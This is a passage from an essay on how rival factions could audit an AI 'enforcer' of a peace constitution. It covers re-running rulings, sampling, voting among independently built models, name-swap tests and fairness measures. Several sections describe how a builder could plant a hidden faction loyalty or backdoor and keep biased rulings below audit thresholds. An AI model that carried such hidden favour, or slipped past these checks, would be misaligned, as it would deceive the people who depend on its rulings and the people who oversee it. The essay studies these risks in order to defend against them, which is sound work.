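A mode labelled "deterministic" is not always reliable. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the deterministic modes of two popular programs, SGLang and vLLM. On Meta's Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights, three of the four set-ups matched in every comparison. The fourth, a version of SGLang's mode, matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between the numbers the model computed while writing a text and those it computed when reading the text back. On Google's Gemma 3 with four billion weights, all four set-ups produced mismatches in every kind of test. Qin and colleagues wrote a replacement and proved mathematically that its scheduling and memory management cannot affect the answer, given some assumptions about the chip and its compiler. It matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, but it is slower than the ordinary modes.

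The enforcer could take its cases one at a time, which would remove the main cause of the problem. A ruling might then take an hour instead of forty minutes, but the delay would harm nobody, because a constitutional court, unlike a company with millions of customers, has little need for speed.

The check is then simple. The agency publishes the wardens' ruling and its record. Engineers in the Highlands confirm that their copy of the enforcer matches the published line, run it on the record with the same seed, and compare its output with the ruling character by character. If the two differ, the Delta and a foreign university can repeat the run. One honest checker is enough to expose a swapped ruling. Unlike a chip's signed report, this check doesn't require trusting whoever made the agency's machines, though the Highlands must trust its own.

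A match shows that the agreed model gave this ruling on this record, but not that the ruling was fair, because every copy of the model shares any bias the foreign company trained into it.

### Secret evidence and missing evidence

Some records can't be made public. The Delta may defend its canal guards by submitting a map of their patrol routes or the name of an informer. If the agency withholds that evidence, nobody else can reproduce the ruling.

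Alves and colleagues have a partial answer. The operator encrypts the request and the answer and publishes the encrypted record. Several parties each hold a share of the key, as in Shamir's scheme, and release their shares only to a sealed machine whose chip reports that it is running the approved program. If someone challenges the ruling, a group of these machines decrypts the record, reruns the request and announces only whether the two answers match.

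The Highlands could confirm that nobody had swapped the ruling, and it wouldn't learn where the guards patrol. But it would depend on chip makers again, which re-running was supposed to avoid, and its lawyers still couldn't read the evidence. The factions could let a lawyer they both accept read the file and report on the ruling, as Britain does with "special advocates" in some national security cases. The Highlands would then have to trust that lawyer too.

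Missing evidence is worse, because re-running the case cannot reveal it. Suppose the Highlands files a survey showing that its wardens patrol a forest, not the border, and the agency drops it before the enforcer sees the case. The enforcer rules against the wardens, the agency publishes the shortened record, and every copy of the enforcer gives the same ruling on it. If each party signs an index of what it filed and the agency signs a receipt, the Highlands can quickly prove the omission. The record also has to include anything the enforcer looks up during a case, such as an entry in a land register.

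A receipt still doesn't protect the Highlands against false budgets, since a false document can be complete.

### How much a sample can show

The factions could afford to re-run every ruling, which would roughly double the computing bill. They couldn't afford to have lawyers read everything, so the natural choice is to have them read a random sample, as election auditors do with ballots.

Suppose the enforcer makes 10,000 decisions, most of them routine approvals, and reviewers find nothing wrong in 300 chosen at random. If 1% of the decisions were faulty, the chance of drawing 300 good ones would be 0.99 to the 300th power, or about 5%. The reviewers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 1%. That is useful to know if the enforcer might be careless, but it still allows nearly a hundred faulty decisions.

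If somebody rigged exactly one decision, the sample would have a 3% chance of including it. To raise that chance to 95%, the reviewers would have to read 9,500 of the 10,000.

Ninety-seven ballots were enough to check California's result because an election adds all the ballots into one total. To fake a win with 61% of the vote, a cheat would have to misreport more than a tenth of the ballots, and a small random sample would almost certainly include some of them. Each ruling, however, takes effect on its own. Anyone who wanted riflemen on the canal would need only one bad ruling and could make sure the other 9,999 were excellent, so a small random sample would probably miss it.

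Contested cases therefore need full review, with people reading the whole record. A faction should be able to demand this for a rival's approved orders as well as its own rejected ones, since the ruling about the canal guards may have hurt the Highlands most. Sampling can cover uncontested routine approvals. The factions can draw the sample the same way they drew the training seed, after the agency has published the list.

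Even full review can miss bias. An enforcer might favour the Port only in cases that a fair judge could decide either way, and then no single ruling would look wrong. Suppose twenty such cases come up in ten years, and a fair enforcer would be equally likely to decide each one for or against the Port. The Port would win twelve or more about 25% of the time by luck alone. Fifteen or more wins would look suspicious, because luck would produce them only about 2% of the time, but an enforcer that stopped at twelve could keep favouring the Port undetected for decades.

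### Several enforcers and a vote

The factions could instead each commission an enforcer from a different builder and go by the majority. Engineers have tried this with ordinary software since the 1970s, under the name N-version programming. Separate teams each write a version of the same program, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the most common answer. This works well if the versions make different mistakes.

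In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities, working alone from the same specification, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program passed more than 99% of a million tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test about ten times as often as expected by chance, and on two tests eight of them failed together. Several students had made the same geometry mistake, such as forgetting one of the ways three points can lie on a line.

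In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers and found that the agents also made shared mistakes. Many of them drew the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing those points. In another case the specification was ambiguous, and some agents chose a different interpretation from the one used in the reference program. Faults caused by ambiguity ought to worry anyone drafting a constitution, because phrases like "armed unit" are deliberately ambiguous.

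Language models that answer questions directly also make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones had more errors in common, even when different companies had made them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their judgments with the majority view of a hundred people.

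| What the researchers counted | If errors were independent | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| tests that two or more of 27 student programs failed (Knight and Leveson) | about 126 | 1,255 |
| tests that two or more of 48 AI-written programs failed (Ron and colleagues) | about 115 | 429 |
| how often two models that are both wrong give the same wrong answer (Kim and colleagues, 71 models) | 33% | 60% |
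| how often a unanimous verdict of nine models is right (Kohli) | 99.99% | 90.9% |

Kohli uses the correlation between judges' errors to calculate a panel's number of effective votes. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of c, the panel is equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)c) independent judges. Kohli's nine judges had a c of 0.391, so they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. With the same correlation, three enforcers would be equivalent to about 1.7. Kohli's best single model did as well as the panel on one set of questions and better on two others.

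The closest evidence to constitutional rulings comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), which tested fifteen models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model got 90.5% right, while a majority vote of all fifteen got 84.3%. On average, the models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Some of the hardest questions unfairly referred to documents that the models had not seen, and the vote included several weak models that a country would never appoint. A vote among the best three might well do better. Still, for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the majority vote did not always choose it.

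Voting helps somewhat. In Ron's experiment, a single program failed on an average of 387 tests in a million and a majority of three failed on 131, although almost a third of all trios still failed at least once. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found that voting among three or five AI-written programs gave less than half the improvement that independent errors would allow, and less than 0.3 of it when one model had written them all. The factions should therefore avoid starting from the same base model. A shared model could also carry a backdoor into all three enforcers.

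All these studies measured honest mistakes, but the factions mostly fear deliberate tampering. If the Port plants a loyalty in the enforcer it commissions, that does not give the Highlands' enforcer the same loyalty, so a vote defends against tampering better than the table suggests. A vote may be hardly any defence against a slant that all three builders absorbed from the same text, such as a habit of taking the capital's side.

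The greater difficulty is political. Each faction has a strong reason to commission an enforcer that leans its own way, since it expects the others to do the same. If the Port and the Delta are allies that year, their enforcers outvote the Highlands' on the wardens, and the ruling is in effect a vote of the factions. Rivest was sceptical of a similar proposal for elections, in which two vendors' systems would check each other. Rivest thought it would be difficult at best to get different vendors to build them, and that the result would probably still depend on software.

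### What a split should trigger

Separately built enforcers may be more useful for warning of a possible error when they disagree than for settling decisions by majority vote. Knight and Leveson describe two systems that used disagreement between paired programs as a warning. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the flaps and slats on the wings, and if their outputs differed by too much for too long, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures. On the railways around Gothenburg in Sweden, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red.

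Both systems fell back on a state that was safe whichever program was wrong, without trying to work out which one was right. A constitution has no fallback that is equally safe for everybody, because delaying an order always suits whoever opposed it, but the factions can choose one that comes close. For example, if the enforcers disagreed about the forest wardens, the Highlands could go on paying the wardens while their rifles stayed locked in an armoury, and a panel of human judges would have thirty days to decide.

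A faction could abuse this by building an enforcer that dissents from everything its rivals do. The remedy is to publish each dissent with the panel's decision on it. If the panel rejects nine in ten of one enforcer's lone dissents, that enforcer could lose the power to put orders on hold until its builder replaces it. Unanimous rulings should also be open to appeal. In Kohli's test, all nine models agreed on about a third of the questions and were wrong on one in eleven of those.

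### When enforcement is faster than review

Review takes time, and speed is one reason to have an AI enforcer. A faction that expects to lose can empty an account in minutes, and it can move the money abroad and put riflemen on the canal before lawyers have read the record.

Supporters reply that the enforcer can act quickly while its decisions remain open to challenge. The factions could separate its powers according to whether their effects can be undone. The enforcer could freeze an account immediately, but the freeze would lapse after fourteen days unless its ruling had survived any challenge. It would have to wait until the fourteen days were over before giving the frozen money to another faction or ordering the destruction of weapons. Alves and colleagues also use a fixed period in which every result is provisional and anybody may demand a re-run, so checkers do the laborious work only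 when somebody objects.

Delay also gives the factions stronger protection. Rivest calls a voting system strongly software-independent if officials can detect an error and correct it without holding the election again, and weakly software-independent if they can only detect it. A re-run that exposes a swapped ruling after the Port has spent the money gives only the weak form of protection.

Alves and colleagues also make the operator put down a deposit, which it loses if a re-run contradicts its result. If the operator would gain G by cheating and the chance of a challenge is p, a deposit of S makes cheating unprofitable on average when pS is greater than (1 − p)G. For a ruling worth 100 million, the deposit must exceed about 11 million if the chance of a challenge is 90%, but 900 million if the chance is 10%. The factions would do better to make sure that somebody always checks than to demand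 a larger deposit. The deposit deters only the agency that runs the enforcer, since a biased model passes every re-run.

Reversing an act does not always undo its effects. If the enforcer wrongly freezes the Highlands' payroll for two weeks in winter, the wardens may go home, and the Delta may be holding the border post when they come back. A faulty enforcer could also freeze two hundred accounts in one night, far more than anyone could review in time, so the factions would need a cap on how many freezes can stand unreviewed. And if an attack moves at machine speed, as a swarm of armed drones would, any delay helps the attacker. That is a good reason to give fast powers to a narrow defensive system with a short list of permitted actions, but a weak reason to let a constitutional enforcer take irreversible actions instantly, because budgets and hiring orders take weeks to have any effect.

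Once the factions publish every record, re-run every ruling and delay whatever they could not undo, the agency in the Port can't swap a ruling without somebody catching it in time. The Highlands is still vulnerable to officials who file false documents, to the human judges who hear contested cases, and to the foreign company if its enforcer favours the Port only when a fair judge might have done the same.

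## Whether there is a neutral standard to check against

A hash check compares the running model with a published file, a replay compares its weights with a declared recipe, and a re-run compares a ruling with the output of another copy. But checking whether the enforcer rules fairly requires comparing it with a fair judge, and the factions may not agree on what a fair judge would do about four hundred riflemen on a canal.

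### Three things "neutral" could mean

When a faction asks for a neutral enforcer, it could be asking for any of the following.

| Meaning | The enforcer fails if | A checker compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| no hidden favour | somebody secretly trained or instructed it to help a faction | the purpose its makers declared |
| like treatment | it rules differently on orders that differ only in who filed them | its own rulings on matching orders |
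| freedom from theory | its rulings depend on a disputed view of how to read the constitution | a correct reading that everybody accepts |

An enforcer can have one of these qualities without the others. If it learned from its training text to side with capital cities, it has no hidden favour, because nobody planted the habit, but it does not treat like cases alike. Another enforcer could treat the factions exactly alike while reading "armed unit" in a way that the Highlands considers plainly wrong.

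Sceptics think no enforcer can be free from theory, and conclude that "neutral" doesn't name anything a faction could check. Their opponents agree that freedom from theory is impossible but say the factions don't need it, because their real fears are hidden favour and unequal treatment, and auditors can test for both.

### One clause, three rulings

Imagine three honest lawyers applying the constitution's clause on armed units to the wardens and the guards.

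The textualist asks what the words ordinarily mean. Four hundred people with rifles under one command are an armed unit wherever they patrol, so both orders are void. The originalist asks what the clause meant to the people who adopted it. They had just fought a war against brigades with artillery, and none of them would have called a canal guard an armed unit, so both orders stand. The purposivist asks what the clause is for, which is to keep the war from starting again. Riflemen on a disputed border are far more likely to restart it than riflemen on a canal, so the wardens' order is void and the guards' order stands.

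The enforcer ruled as the purposivist would, so the Highlands may have lost without anybody cheating. But the ruling would look the same if whoever wrote the enforcer's prompt chose a purposive reading because only the Highlands has men on a disputed border.

Choosing which lawyer to follow takes a reason, such as respect for the people who adopted the text or concern for the people who live under it now, and the lawyers disagree about which reason should decide. If the enforcer's instructions leave the choice open, the model will still make it by reading the clause in some way. Coan and Surden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, describe asking GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, two leading models of early 2024, whether the governor of Colorado could stay in someone's house without permission. The Third Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from lodging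 soldiers in private homes in peacetime unless the owner consents. The models gave opposite answers because only one stuck to the literal meaning of "soldier". Both explanations were persuasive, and a user who saw only one would not have known there was a choice.

### Models as constitutional judges

In their main experiment, Coan and Surden told the same two models to act as Supreme Court justices and answer two questions, one about abortion and one about race in university admissions, under the law as it stood on 1 June 2022. They asked each question with four sets of instructions, two of which called the justice an originalist. The longer of these two added that original meaning is settled only if at least 75% of the public at the time would have recognised it, and that otherwise a judge may turn to precedent, prudence and moral reasoning.

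| Instructions | Are all bans on elective abortion before viability unconstitutional? | Should the Court stop universities from using race in admissions? |
|---|---|---|
| no method named | yes | no |
| liberal, with a constitution whose meaning develops over time | yes | no |
| originalist, short description | no | yes |
| originalist, long description | yes | yes |

GPT-4 and Claude gave the same answer in every cell, and the answers mostly followed the instructions. The two originalist rows matter most to anyone drafting a peace agreement, because both name originalism but led to opposite rulings on abortion. The article's table has "yes" in the bottom right cell, but according to its discussion both models kept the existing precedent, which would be "no".

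Coan and Surden then gave the models standard arguments against each answer and told them to rewrite their decisions. Both models reversed themselves every time. That would be alarming in a judge, but the abortion follow-up, the one they print, gave only one side's case and stated its conclusions as facts, so a model that tends to agree with users would be likely to change its answer. They call the exercise an illustration and warn against generalising from it.

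They call the broader lesson the "law of conservation of judgment". Handing a constitutional question to a model only shifts the value judgment to whoever chose the model and wrote the prompt, or to the model's training. In the three-faction country, those people are the foreign company and whoever signs the prompt.

Later work finds the same sensitivity in other legal questions, though perhaps less of it in the best models. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026) asked models what legal language ordinarily means and found that slight changes to a question's format could lead to wildly different conclusions. They warn that a party with an interest in the outcome could exploit this. The models' answers also matched human judgments moderately at best. *Speaking of Language* (2026), a review of research on how models discuss language, reports that the leading models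 are less sensitive to framing than smaller ones but still sometimes give an implausible answer to a yes-or-no question. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) conclude that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers.

In the largest measurement of disagreement, *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025), five open-weight models judged whether replies in real chatbot conversations obeyed 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule about recognising a right to equality and fair treatment, this happened in over 85%. Nobody had biased these models towards a side, so builders who work honestly from the same text can still produce enforcers that disagree.

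Comparing the enforcer with human judges doesn't supply a neutral standard. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o an appeal in a war crimes case that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The versions varied in whether they portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, as with law students. The judges were influenced by sympathy but not by precedent. A textualist might call GPT-4o more neutral than the judges, while somebody who thinks mercy belongs in the law would say it had missed something.

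### Two kinds of fairness that can't both hold

Even if the factions agreed on what counts as a breach, they would have to choose between measures of equal treatment, because some of those measures conflict. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves this for systems that give each case a probability, as an enforcer might do to decide which orders to examine first.

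The governed could reasonably demand calibration, which requires a score to mean the same thing for everybody. If the enforcer gives orders an 80% chance of being breaches, then four in five of them should turn out to be breaches, whichever faction filed them. Another reasonable demand is balance, which requires that the average score for lawful orders not depend on who filed them, and the same for the average score for breaches.

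In this example, the Port and the Highlands each file ten orders. Five of the Port's are breaches and two of the Highlands' are.

| | The Port | The Highlands |
|---|---|---|
| orders scored 80% | 5, of which 4 are breaches | none |
| orders scored 20% | 5, of which 1 is a breach | 10, of which 2 are breaches |
| average score of a lawful order | 32% | 20% |
| average score of a breach | 68% | 20% |

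Although the scores are perfectly calibrated, the Port can correctly complain that its lawful orders are scored as more suspicious than the Highlands' lawful orders. The Highlands can answer, also correctly, that the Port breaks the rules more often and the scores should reflect that.

Adjusting the scores can't satisfy both. Let x be the average score of a lawful order and y the average score of a breach, and suppose each is the same for both factions. If the scores are calibrated, each faction's scores add up to its number of breaches. That gives 5x + 5y = 5 for the Port and 8x + 2y = 2 for the Highlands, which simplify to x + y = 1 and 4x + y = 1. So x must be 0 and y must be 1, which means the enforcer would have to know in advance which orders are breaches. The same is true of any two factions, by the theorem, unless they commit breaches at the same rate.

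The factions can work around this by choosing one measure and writing it down. But a promise to "treat the factions equally" leaves the measure unspecified, and after a ruling each faction will prefer the measure that helps it.

### The case for settling for less

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) largely agrees with the sceptics but still defends measurement. It argues that complete political neutrality isn't feasible because what counts as neutral is subjective and because bias enters through the training data, the algorithms and the users. But it also argues, following the philosopher Joseph Raz, that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and it proposes eight techniques for getting closer to it. These apply to a single answer, to everything one system produces, or to all the AI models that people use. Techniques of the last kind offer little help to a country with one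 enforcer, since a citizen who dislikes its slant can't consult another.

People who think neutrality requires only like treatment and the absence of hidden favour can add that both are easier to define. Hidden favour is a fact about what somebody did, and auditors can look for it by testing whether the enforcer favours each likely beneficiary. They can test for like treatment by swapping the parties' names, as the Highlands' engineers did with their copy of the weights, without having a theory of the constitution or knowing which ruling is correct. If the enforcer voids an order from the Highlands and allows the same order from the Delta, then under any theory at least one of those rulings is wrong.

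The direction of the changes matters as much as their number. Changing a name will sometimes change a language model's ruling by chance. If the auditors swap the Highlands and the Delta in 300 past orders and 18 rulings change, chance alone should hurt each faction about equally often. The probability that at least 15 of the 18 would go against the Highlands by chance is about 0.4%.

Where an order mentions all three factions, auditors can also run it with the names in all six arrangements. They can run each case twice, with a different faction's lawyers speaking last each time, which seems wise given the reversals Coan and Surden reported.

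Deciding what to swap is difficult. If the auditors change only the word "Highlands" to "Delta", the wardens still patrol a disputed border, and the enforcer will probably still void the order. If they also move the wardens to a canal, the enforcer may allow it. The Highlands will say the second test reveals the bias, because the Highlands is on the border and a rule that is harsher on borders is therefore harsher on the Highlands. The Delta will say the border is what the case is about. Treating like cases alike requires a view of which facts make them alike, and the textualist and the purposivist have different views, so their dispute about theory recurs on a smaller scale in the choice of what to swap.

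Everyone can agree on a smaller standard, which is that the governor's name, the faction's language and the spelling of its villages should make no difference to the enforcer's decisions. If a company planted a bias for the Port, it would probably tie the bias to one of these details, unless it was clever enough to use geography instead.

### The companies' own measures

AI companies already publish scores for political bias, each using a test it designed itself. Anthropic has reported its results since Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025. Its test gives a model two requests on one topic from opposing sides. In an example from eWeek's *Anthropic*, one prompt asks the model to argue that the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, strengthens healthcare, and the other asks it to argue that the law weakens it. A grader then judges whether the two answers are equally helpful and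 acknowledge the other side, and how often the model refuses. In November 2025 Anthropic published even-handedness scores of 95% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 94% for Claude Opus 4.1, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the grader and one of the models being graded. As a check, Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports GPT-5's grades on a sample of 250 prompts. The two graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Whether Llama 4 is badly biased or only somewhat evasive therefore depends partly on whether politely avoiding a request counts as even-handed. If the enforcer did that to the Highlands while helping the Delta, the Highlands would say it doesn't.

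Anthropic released the test so that others could run it, which is more than most companies do. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) quotes the company's concession that "there is no agreed-upon definition of political bias". Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic published the results while the Trump administration was stepping up a campaign against "woke AI". That campaign gave the company a reason to want a good score on its own test, whatever its motives for writing it.

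OpenAI had published its own definition a month earlier in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). The paper reports that OpenAI's models stay nearly objective when prompts are neutral or slightly slanted, and show moderate bias when prompts are emotionally charged. Biased responses usually gave a personal opinion, covered one side more fully, or added to the user's heated language. GPT-5 showed 30% less bias than earlier models. These faults overlap only partly with what Anthropic measures. A model that warmly agreed with every user might look even-handed in paired prompts, because it would flatter both sides equally, but it would do badly on OpenAI's criteria.

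Outsiders have measured slant in other ways. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) mentions a Washington Post finding that leading models gave neutral or left-leaning answers to political questions. Andrew Hall of Stanford and two co-authors asked users how slanted the answers seemed, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. Users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, and a small change to the prompt made many models' answers more neutral and more trusted. Asking users is useful for the three factions because their beliefs about the enforcer affect whether the peace holds. But the result depends on who is in the panel. Because the Port has more people than the Highlands, a survey of a random sample of the country could show the enforcer to be neutral even if most Highlanders thought it was not.

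### Washington's definition of "unbiased"

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which covers the language models that federal agencies buy. Its two principles require models to be truthful and admit uncertainty, and to stay politically neutral, without slanting their answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, had said the order was mainly aimed at DEI, according to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025).

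Few people would object to a model that admits uncertainty. The word "dogmas" is more contentious, because people seldom use it for their own beliefs. People who regard DEI programmes as a slant will think the order removes one, while those who regard them as ordinary fairness will think it adds one. Both groups could accept the order's rule that developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asked for them or can readily see them, which is close to a ban on hidden favouritism.

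The wording then changed repeatedly. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the December memo that put the order into effect, left out the DEI example. *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, describes how the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for other agencies, put the example back in a draft contract clause in March 2026 and removed it in June. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies still had major objections to the June draft, including its "unbiased AI principles". The version that GSA issued around the start of October mostly dropped that phrase and asked only for "reasonable efforts" to make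 models factual. But on 20 October the Pentagon told its buyers in a memo that following the original principles was mandatory, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

The methods of checking are as one-sided as the definition. The December memo lets agencies rely largely on vendors' documents, including vendors' tests with pairs of political prompts, and advises agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practicable. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves. GSA's clause, as Will (2026) explains in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, instead lets the government run automated tests for bias, "unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government". Under the June draft, the government didn't have to show contractors its benchmarks in advance. Secret tests are hard to game,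 but a contractor that fails one can't tell whether it failed for being biased or for disagreeing with the tester.

The government can defend all this as a buyer's choice. McMullan and Frazier think it may decline to buy models that don't meet its specifications, though forcing a company to label its model "unbiased" would probably violate the First Amendment. A company that dislikes the terms can sell to somebody else, but the Highlands couldn't leave the country if it disliked the Port's definition of neutral. A standard that one side writes therefore matters much more under an enforcer than in a purchasing contract.

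### What the factions could settle in advance

The factions can't find a standard free of theory, but they can choose one together before anyone knows whom it will favour. In one experiment of this kind, people picked rules for AI without knowing how the rules might affect them. They became more concerned with fairness and with protecting the worst-off. The factions could negotiate over invented orders from "Faction A" and "Faction B" without knowing which of them would be in A's position.

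The constitution could say how to read it, for example by ordinary meaning first and by purpose only where that is unclear. This should reduce disagreement. A study by He and colleagues took the five rules on which its five models disagreed most and had every model use the same method. The researchers tried twelve methods in turn. Disagreement was highest, or nearly so, when they named no method. How much a method helped depended on the rule, and for some rules only a few methods helped.

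Naming a method isn't enough, as the two originalist prompts showed. Originalism "can't generate internal agreement among its own adherents", according to an opinion piece in The New Republic. Checking that the enforcer followed the method would also be difficult. Ringe (2026), in *Classifying Interpretive Canons at the Sentence Level*, tested whether four models could identify the method behind individual sentences in decisions of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. Their average scores ranged from 70 to 79 out of 100. They were usually best at recognising appeals to wording and worst at recognising appeals to a provision's place in the wider law. The method a sentence names also may not be what decided the case.

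The factions could also rewrite the vague clauses. He and colleagues had a small model redraft five rules to reduce disagreement among twelve ways of reading them. Their measure is 0 when all twelve readings agree, about 0.41 when one differs, and 1 when they split evenly. Average scores fell from between 0.27 and 0.41 to between 0.02 and 0.10. But a rule to "discourage and oppose" torture became a rule not to "promote or condone" it. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning, yet a reply that ignored the subject would arguably break the old rule and satisfy the new one. The factions should read every redraft as closely as the original.

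Negotiators who can't define "armed unit" may still agree on whether particular groups count as one. They might agree, for example, that three hundred uniformed dam guards who carry rifles and answer to a faction's interior office are an armed unit, and that forty rangers who carry one rifle per patrol against bears are not. If all three factions signed rulings on two hundred such cases, with a short reason for each, they could test any version of the enforcer against those rulings, and the enforcer could cite them in later cases.

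OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already pairs its principles with sample prompts and examples of good and bad answers. *Courts for AI Constitutions* (Darmon and Reed, 2026) proposes that AI companies go further and set up internal courts of five to seven full-time staff. The courts would publish reasoned opinions on hard cases, and models would learn from the opinions and consult them. The paper contrasts this with Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on Meta's social networks. The board decided fewer than 250 cases in five years, and its decisions applied only to nearly identical posts, which limited their use in other disputes.

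The reasons matter for the factions too. If the dam guards are an armed unit because of their number and chain of command, the canal guards are one too. If they are an armed unit because the dam stands near the border, the canal guards may not be. The negotiators will find disagreements about these reasons while they are still arguing about Faction A, which is much better than finding them after the Delta has hired its men. Darmon and Reed would keep their court inside the company, partly because only the company can change the weights, but the three factions would have to keep theirs outside it because the company is one of the parties they are checking.

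The company could train the enforcer to repeat the two hundred rulings without learning anything more general. So the factions should agree on another batch of rulings after the company has handed over the weights, and test the enforcer on those.

Some rulings will change by accident when the auditors swap names, so the factions need to agree on how many changes to allow. With 300 swapped orders, they might allow up to two. An enforcer whose rulings depend on the name 1 time in 500 would then pass about 98% of the time, while one whose rulings depend on it 1 time in 50 would pass about 6% of the time. The factions should also agree that the changes may not mostly hurt the same faction.

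A cheat can hide biased rulings within the test's tolerance. A tolerance of one ruling in five hundred allows twenty in ten thousand, and the Port might need only three. For contested cases, the factions could therefore run the real order again with the names swapped and send the case to human judges if the ruling changes.

### The disagreements that would remain

The factions would still disagree about new kinds of orders. Model cases about riflemen would not settle whether software that can shut down a rival's power station is an armed unit. The factions would add cases as new orders came up, but by then each would know which answer it wanted.

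Some complaints would be about the constitution itself. If its revenue shares favour the Port, an enforcer that applies them perfectly will favour the Port every year. The Highlands might also think that fairness requires extra help for the region that lost most in the war, and that treating the regions alike would keep them unequal. An audit can't settle these complaints, because the auditors and the Highlands would agree about everything the enforcer does.

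An experiment could show how much of the dispute testing cannot settle. Researchers would write a few hundred invented orders, leaving out the factions' names and recognisable places, and have lawyers from all three factions rule on them separately. The lawyers would then receive the agreed method and the model cases and rule on a fresh set of orders. If the Port's lawyers then agreed with the Highlands' lawyers as often as with one another, the remaining disagreement would come from the ordinary difficulty of law, and the factions could reasonably judge an enforcer only on whether it secretly favours a faction and whether it treats like cases alike. If the lawyers still divided by faction, they would be disagreeing about the standard, and no test of the enforcer could settle who was right. The experiment by He and colleagues is the closest to this, but its interpreters were models with nothing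 at stake, and they judged chatbot conversations.

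## Who is able to do the checking

Even if the factions agreed on a standard, few of the people living under the enforcer could apply it themselves. A farmer in the Highlands can't replay a training run or interpret a model's activations, and has to trust someone else's report of the result. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2009) ruled that, at least in elections, citizens must be able to check the essential steps and the result without specialist knowledge.

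### Two million votes inside a machine

In Germany's 2005 federal election, about two million people voted on computers from the Dutch company Nedap, which stored the votes only electronically and printed the totals. Two complainants asked the court to void the results where voters had used the machines. They offered no proof of cheating and argued that nobody could have found any. The interior ministry had kept the test reports from the public to protect Nedap's trade secrets. The machines could print a checksum, a short code used to identify their software, but the same software calculated it, so a rigged version could print whatever code the inspectors expected.

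The ministry replied that a government institute had tested the design, that local officials had checked the machines before the election, and that every polling station could compare the number of votes with the number of voters. The judges found this insufficient and held that citizens must be able to check the main steps of an election "reliably and without any special prior technical knowledge". Such checks expose manipulation and let people refute unfounded suspicions. Faking paper ballots on a large scale takes a lot of effort and carries a high risk of discovery, whereas one altered program can shift votes on every machine that runs it. Comparing the totals shows that a machine recorded the right number of votes, but not that it credited them to the right parties.

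The judges also held that neither official testing nor publishing the test reports or source code could replace the citizen's own check, since only specialists can evaluate the reports and code. An AI company would be likely to offer both substitutes. A paper record that each voter sees before it goes into a box would be enough, because anyone can count paper. This is close to Rivest's software independence, but it also requires that ordinary people can do the counting.

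The court struck down the ordinance that had allowed the machines. It kept the underlying law, so machines with a separate record of each vote could still be allowed, and it let the 2005 result stand because there was no sign that any machine had gone wrong. EDRi's *No e-voting in Germany* (2009) reported that the country would not use electronic voting in that September's election.

### What the farmer could check

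Most ways of checking an AI enforcer fail this test. Only specialists can follow a zero-knowledge proof or a probe, and publishing the weights resembles publishing the source code, which the judges considered and found insufficient. The farmer could check a re-run ruling just by comparing two texts, but would have to trust the computer that produced the second one.

People without training could check some parts of the scheme. The factions can draw the training seed with dice in a public square. Anyone can add up the revenue shares, or see from the published case records that the enforcer voided an order for riflemen on a border and allowed one for riflemen on a canal. But an untrained person can't check whether the enforcer would have ruled the same way if the factions had been reversed. They can understand the name-swapping test, which is meant to show this, but they need somebody else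 to run it.

One reply is that human courts would fail this standard too. Nobody can inspect a judge's mind, and Germans accept this court's rulings based on its published reasons. The judges tied their rule to elections, from which every other office draws its authority, and allowed exceptions even there, such as postal voting to help more people take part. The reply is fair, but the judges' worry about scale applies more to an AI enforcer than to a court. A corrupt judge affects some cases, and colleagues may notice, while one biased model would decide every case in the country. On a strict reading, the German standard would let the enforcer draft rulings for people to issue, but not issue them itself.

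### Experts with a grudge

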